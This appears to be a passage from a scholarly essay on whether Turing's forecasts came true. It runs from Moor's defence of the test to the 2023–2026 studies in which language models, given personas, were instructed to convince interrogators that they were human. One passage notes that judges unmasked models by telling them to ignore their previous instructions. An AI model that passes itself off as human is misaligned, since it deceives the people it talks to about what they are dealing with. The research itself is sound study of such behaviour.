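Moor thinks that reports of the death of the test, and of AI, are premature. His defence goes back to a 1976 paper, which Saygin and colleagues summarise. Many readers had taken the test as an operational definition of intelligence, under which being intelligent just means passing. Moor instead treats passing as inductive evidence that a machine thinks. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts this view with the behaviourist view that thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks.

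Moor gave two reasons for expecting the test to provide good evidence. The interrogator can examine, directly or indirectly, almost any activity that we would count as evidence of thinking. The test is also severe, because skill in a single activity, however complex, is not enough to pass. Moor considered a pass sufficient grounds for concluding that a machine thinks, but he would withdraw that conclusion if later evidence counted against it. If we opened a successful machine and found Block's enormous list of stored replies, for example, Moor could change his mind and still maintain that we had been justified in calling the machine intelligent before we looked inside.

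Douglas Stalker objected in 1978 that thinking might not be the best explanation of a machine's success, because its physical structure, program and surroundings could explain its behaviour entirely. Moor replied that both explanations could be true. A complete mechanical account might list thousands of instructions or millions of changes in the machine's circuits, and a description in terms of thinking could be much easier to follow. This is persuasive, but it shows only that the two explanations are compatible. Stalker could still ask why the mental one is needed, since we can also explain a thermostat fully in mechanical terms and do not usually add that it thinks.

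Moor reads the test as a way to gather inductive evidence that a machine thinks, so he can reject Turing's forecast and still keep the test. A pass would be equally good evidence whenever it happened. He also does not treat passing as necessary for intelligence, since a machine might show in other ways that it thinks.

In the book, Moor offers three arguments for keeping the test, which he calls the intelligence attribution, methodological and visionary arguments. The first concerns when we are entitled to call something intelligent, the subject of the inductive reading. On the methodological argument he seems to have changed his mind somewhat, because in 1976 he had conceded that the test was of little value in guiding research. The visionary argument appeals to Turing's long-term prospect for AI, and a missed deadline does little to weaken it.

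### Whether anyone could write the program

Bruce Edmonds questions whether programmers could deliberately write a program that would pass. This bears more directly on Turing's word "possible" than any contest does. Jodi Crisp (2001), a student, gives the main steps of his argument in *Edmonds*, which quotes and discusses his paper at length. Edmonds prefers a long-term version of the test, in which the machine must convince people over a considerable period, interrupted by dealings with the rest of the world. It would need a credible past, a believable culture and a knowledge of social conventions, and a programmer can't deduce most of this from general principles. Edmonds admits that people might fail his version when ill or distracted.

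Edmonds then argues that a program may exist in the mathematical sense without there being any planned way to find it. He is answering the argument that programmers could build a machine that passes the test because people can pass it and a computer program might be able to reproduce whatever their brains do. His example uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can answer this question in every case. For any fixed number of programs, the right answers form a finite list, so some machine that stores the list must exist. But no method can produce the correct list for every number, because such a method would solve the halting problem.

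This shows that the tempting argument is invalid, but not that planning can't produce a program for human conversation. Edmonds allows that methods with a random element, such as evolution, might find programs that planning can't produce, but he wonders whether we should call the result artificial. If scientists assembled a human embryo molecule by molecule and a woman gave birth to it, the child would grow up to pass his test, but it would be odd to call the child's intelligence artificial.

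Edmonds's view resembles Turing's, since Turing also wanted to educate a child-like program, but Edmonds's test is longer. A machine that needs years among people to sustain a friendship might need much less time among them to get through a five-minute conversation with a stranger. Edmonds's argument is therefore weaker against Turing's first forecast than against a machine passing Edmonds's own test.

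Ronald and Sipper suppose that a machine has already passed the test and ask what use it would be to people. They argue that once machines take part in social dealings, unresolved questions of trust and responsibility may matter more than how well the machines reason.

### The proposed replacements

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci argue that Turing's test encourages trickery, since programmers can do well by fooling judges with shallow symbol manipulation. They propose a test named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century that a computing machine could not originate anything. Roughly, a machine passes if it produces something that its designers can't explain. Turing had replied to Lovelace that machines often surprised him, but their test requires more than surprise, because a designer may be surprised by a result and then work out where it came from. Turing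 also foresaw that the makers of a successful machine might be unable to explain how it worked. This is a difficulty for the new test, since a machine that isn't creative could pass because its designers don't understand it.

Gerald Erion draws on René Descartes, who suggested in 1637 that one could tell people from machines by their use of language and by their actions. Erion interprets the criterion of actions as a test of common sense. He considers the two criteria together a stronger test than Turing's and recommends them as a guide for AI research.

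In Harnad's hierarchy, which Akman and Blackburn summarise, the typed test is T2 and the robot test is T3. At T4 the machine's internal workings must also match a person's in detail, and at T5 the machine must match a person in every detectable way. Harnad thinks T3 is the right level for cognitive science, and he rejects the idea that passing a Turing test would be a mere trick. A program that barely met Turing's forecast would fall short even of T2, because interrogators would identify it correctly in 70 per cent of games.

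## Later tests of the forecast, from 2008 to 2026

Moor had expected a very long wait before any program fooled someone in a five-minute conversation, but one did so in less than nine years. In October 2008, a program called Elbot fooled three of the twelve judges in the final of the Loebner contest at the University of Reading.

### The Reading contests of 2008 and 2014

The 2008 final resembled Turing's game more closely than the Dartmouth contest had, because each judge questioned a program and a person in parallel for five minutes. In *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel-paired imitation game*, Shah and Warwick (2010) evaluated almost a hundred of these tests and reported that no machine reached 30 per cent. But they thought the programs had improved considerably on ELIZA, because the programs could recall information and talk about personal interests.

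Elbot fooled three of the twelve judges, or 25 per cent, and one more would have taken it past Turing's figure of 30 per cent. A program that fools 30 per cent of judges on average has about an even chance of fooling no more than three out of twelve, so the result doesn't show whether Elbot was good enough to fulfil the forecast.

In June 2014 Kevin Warwick of Reading organised another contest, at the Royal Society in London, to mark sixty years since Turing's death. A program called Eugene Goostman fooled 33 per cent of the judges, and Warwick announced that a machine had passed Turing's test for the first time. Goostman's programmers had made it pose as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in a second language. Judges could blame the boy's age or his English for ignorant or irrelevant replies, much as Whalen's janitor had an excuse for knowing very little.

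The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman"* (2014), described questioning a public version of the program. When he asked how many legs a camel has, it said between two and four, maybe three, and it gave the same answer about an ant. Vladimir Veselov, one of Goostman's creators, agreed that the conditions of the contest had made things simpler and that the result was not a scientific breakthrough.

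Aaronson also objected that the announcement had turned Turing's forecast into a pass mark. Harnad made the same point in *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll* (2014), where he called the 30 per cent figure a throwaway remark. He held that a machine passes only if it can do everything a real pen-pal can do, for a lifetime if need be. He conceded that the programs of 2014 could no doubt fool 30 per cent of people for five minutes, but he thought this was a meaningless fact about the people.

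Harnad's concession may have been too generous. Each judge had five minutes for both conversations, and one judge, the computer scientist Luke Hunsberger, estimated that this left time for only four or five exchanges with each player. Turing's wording arguably permits such a short test, but a margin of three percentage points in a single contest is weak evidence that Goostman fulfilled the forecast, even fourteen years late.

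Shieber, who had refereed the first Loebner contest, thought the forecast was weak. It allowed judges to do much better than chance and limited them to five minutes, so he suggested that ELIZA had arguably fulfilled it some thirty-five years early. If he was right, the forecast was true when Moor declared it false. His argument depends on how often ELIZA fools people, which researchers did not measure carefully until the 2020s.

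### Language models in the three-party game

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, began with two-party tests of large language models, programs that learn from text to predict what comes next. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they found that interrogators judged the best version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human in 49.7 per cent of games, compared with 22 per cent for ELIZA and only 66 per cent for real people. In a later two-party study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, GPT-4 reached 54 per cent, against 67 per cent for people, and its successor GPT-4o reached 77 per cent in a replication. The GPT-4 and GPT-4o rates are far above Turing's 30 per cent, but they come from a game in which an interrogator may call everyone human.

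In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) removed this difficulty by making interrogators choose between a person and a machine. They released the first results in 2025 and published them in May 2026 along with a longer test. The first two groups of participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the hidden human. The interrogator typed to the person and the machine on a split screen, could ask anything, and had five minutes in total before choosing.

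Some of the models received only a minimal prompt, written instructions to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that they were human, along with the rules of the game and some recent news. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that interrogators could recognise a weak program.

The table gives each system's fooling rate. A dash means that the system did not take part.

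| System | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
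| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

Interrogators were right only 27 per cent of the time when GPT-4.5 used its persona. The Dartmouth student newspaper had reversed Turing's number in 1999, and its version happened to match this result almost exactly.

Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if interrogators did no better than chance at picking out the human. By that standard, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed with a persona and failed without one. The persona mattered much less for Turing's forecast, because without it both models were still judged human more than 30 per cent of the time on average, although both fell slightly below that among the students. Using a persona also seems fair, since Turing asked what programmers could make a computer do, and Jones and Bergen point out that ELIZA's behaviour also comes from instructions that a person wrote.

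The figures for ELIZA count against Shieber, though not decisively. ELIZA won 31 of its 133 five-minute games, and a program with a true fooling rate of 30 per cent would do that badly only about 5 per cent of the time. Among the online workers alone, ELIZA's rate was 27 per cent, and 73 games are too few to distinguish that from Turing's 30 per cent. Many of those who chose ELIZA did so because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. Nobody in 1966 had that expectation, because it comes from using modern chatbots, but people then might have been more trusting of ELIZA for other reasons. The modern rate suggests that ELIZA falls a little short of Turing's mark, but it doesn't show how the program would have done against an average interrogator in 1966 or 2000.

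### How the study compares with Turing's terms

The three-party design matches the standard reading of the forecast. Interrogators knew that one of the two players was a machine, compared them directly and had to make one identification. On the gender reading, the study doesn't test the forecast, because nobody was trying to pick out a woman. Jones and Bergen also didn't run games in which a man imitates a woman, which Copeland's scoring requires to decide whether a machine passes the test.

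The students and online workers were plausible average interrogators. Two years after his paper, Turing said that the jury "should not be expert about machines", and these participants were not selected for any expertise. Neither age, knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy consistently across the two groups. The students did better than the online workers, perhaps because they could ask their fellow students about the campus.

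The five-minute limit matches Turing's, assuming his covers both players. Half the games had eight messages or fewer. The study offered no prize for being convincing or for guessing correctly, so the hidden people may have tried less hard than Turing's player B, who is supposed to help the interrogator.

The models greatly exceed Turing's storage figure of 10⁹ bits. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that it adjusts during training. Even at one bit each, they would take up about 400 times Turing's figure, and in practice they take up much more. The first results also appeared 75 years after his paper, when he had predicted about fifty. Turing was right that programmers could reach this level of play, but the study does not support his date or his storage estimate.

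### Longer and stricter tests

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games in which 205 online workers had to talk for the full fifteen minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. The median conversation with each player contained 22 messages. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games and LLaMa in 56 per cent. In the earlier five-minute games, online workers had picked ELIZA 27 per cent of the time and LLaMa 65 per cent. LLaMa's lower score in the longer games means the extra time may have helped interrogators a little, but both language models stayed far above Turing's mark.

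A stricter experiment in New Zealand gave the opposite result. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) ran 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo and set no time limit. They also ran 37 games in which a man imitated a woman, to provide the comparison Copeland thinks Turing intended. They kept people from the computer science and philosophy departments out of the games with the machine. All but one of the interrogators identified the machine, so it fooled about 3 per cent of them. Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims about language models passing the test lack support.

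This is strong evidence about the system they tested, but not about how well another model or prompt could have done. They instructed GPT-4-Turbo to answer formally, in no more than two sentences, and to rarely ask questions. Jones and Bergen gave their persona nearly the opposite instructions. The model was also older than GPT-4.5, and the games were longer, so several differences could explain the gap. Length alone seems unlikely to explain it, given how well the models did in fifteen-minute games.

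Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tried to make the game harder for the machine by moving it to Finland. Finnish is scarcer than English in models' training text, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language, so they predicted that judges would identify the machine more easily. To reduce the researcher's contribution to the machine's success, they described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2, asked it to suggest a prompt for the imitator, and used the result. The prompt described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who hesitated, forgot details and sometimes left sentences incomplete.

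In 36 games in May 2026, judges correctly identified the human in 17, chose the machine in 16 and were undecided in three. Counting the undecided games against the machine, it fooled judges 44 per cent of the time. Colloquial Finnish misled the judges. They treated it as a sign of a human author in 23 of the judgements they made during the games, and were right in two, wrong in 15 and undecided in six.

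The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, much longer than Turing specified, but each participant played judge and hidden human at once, and judges asked only about five questions on average. The researchers also told the model how long the human's answer was, so that length wouldn't give the model away. The result therefore extends the earlier findings more convincingly to another language than to long interrogations.

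It also weakens a conclusion drawn from the American study. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's announcement of that study, Bergen suggested that models were better at appearing human than at working out what that would take. By May 2026, a newer model could work this out well enough when asked.

Other experiments in 2026 changed the format of the imitation game further. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models held group discussions in which everyone judged whether the others were human, and participants still sometimes mistook the models for people. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges for *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (2026), but conversation was only one of six tasks, which also included writing captions and naming the colours in a scene.

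In the newest variant, a machine must pass for a particular person. For *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and had that author's friends and colleagues question it. Interrogators chose the system over the author in 7 of 20 rounds, or 35 per cent, and over another friend imitating the author in 7 of 10. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from guessing. The game also limited players to a set topic, partly to prevent questions such as what the interrogator had given the author for a birthday. The first Loebner contest had restricted its judges in a similar way, though deceiving someone's friends is a much harder task than the one Turing set.

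### Whether the results show only credulity

In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the test measures human gullibility and that passing it hardly matters. He likens GPT-4.5's persona, a slangy introvert, to Goostman's, a Ukrainian boy, and notes that ELIZA beat ChatGPT when ChatGPT had no persona. He also doubts that the models could deceive a trained judge for hours.

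The comparison with ELIZA is accurate for GPT-4o, which scored lower, but only by two percentage points. GPT-4.5 without a persona scored higher than ELIZA, though in both groups the difference could have been due to chance. With personas, both models clearly beat ELIZA. The same interrogators who accepted GPT-4.5 as human rejected ELIZA in 77 per cent of games, so they did not take every program for a human.

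Credulity also has a limited effect when an interrogator must choose between two players. Someone who finds both completely convincing can only guess, and will choose the machine half the time. That would fulfil Turing's forecast, but it would not produce GPT-4.5's 73 per cent. To score so high, a machine has to seem more human than most of the people it plays against. Jones and Bergen suggest that GPT-4.5 does this by matching interrogators' ideas of human behaviour more closely than real people do. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the player to ignore its previous instructions. Weintraub had recommended gibberish for unmasking his own program in 1991.

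Turing predicted how often average interrogators would correctly identify the machine, however credulous they were. Marcus may well be right that a trained judge would do better and that fooling people for a few minutes is a poor measure of intelligence, but neither point affects whether the forecast came true. Rapaport wrote in 2000 that a program would eventually pass partly because people tend to treat whatever they interact with as human.

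### The second forecast in 2026

Rapaport returned to the subject in January 2026 with *Has AI Succeeded?*, arguing that the use of words has changed as Turing forecast, but that general educated opinion has not changed, or not fully.

Rapaport connects the two changes with two meanings of "AI". To the public, AI now means systems that people can talk to and use every day for answers, advice and companionship. In this sense, he writes, AI has succeeded, a machine has passed the Turing test, and the use of words has altered. In the older sense, AI is the study of how far computation can reproduce thinking. He considers that project unfinished and says general educated opinion has not yet declared the test passed. He later calls educated opinion "at the very least, divided".

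Rapaport explains the division by distinguishing credulous judges, who have an ordinary conversation and notice nothing unlike a person, from incredulous judges, who are experts probing for particular features of intelligence. He lists eighteen of these features, including planning, acting without a prompt, revising beliefs and caring about truth, and argues that the language models he considered lacked many of them. He presents the list as research goals and admits that models improve so quickly that they may already do some of the things he says they cannot. An incredulous judge's verdict from January 2026 may therefore soon be out of date.

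The test is hard to use as a measure of educated opinion, because a person can accept that GPT-4.5 passed while denying that it thinks. Turing's second forecast was about whether people could say that machines think, and Rapaport comes closer to that question when he says that most people no longer regard "machines can think" as a contradiction in terms. A 1958 Merriam-Webster dictionary defined one sense of "machine" as something unintelligent, whereas Rapaport quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter as saying that language models do things "very much like thinking", if in a somewhat alien way.

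That is a real change since 1950, but Turing forecast more than the end of a contradiction in terms. People who ask a model for advice may treat it as intelligent without ever saying that it thinks, so their habits are only indirect evidence of how they use words. And when people do say that it thinks, educated people, including Marcus and Temtsin's group, still contradict them.
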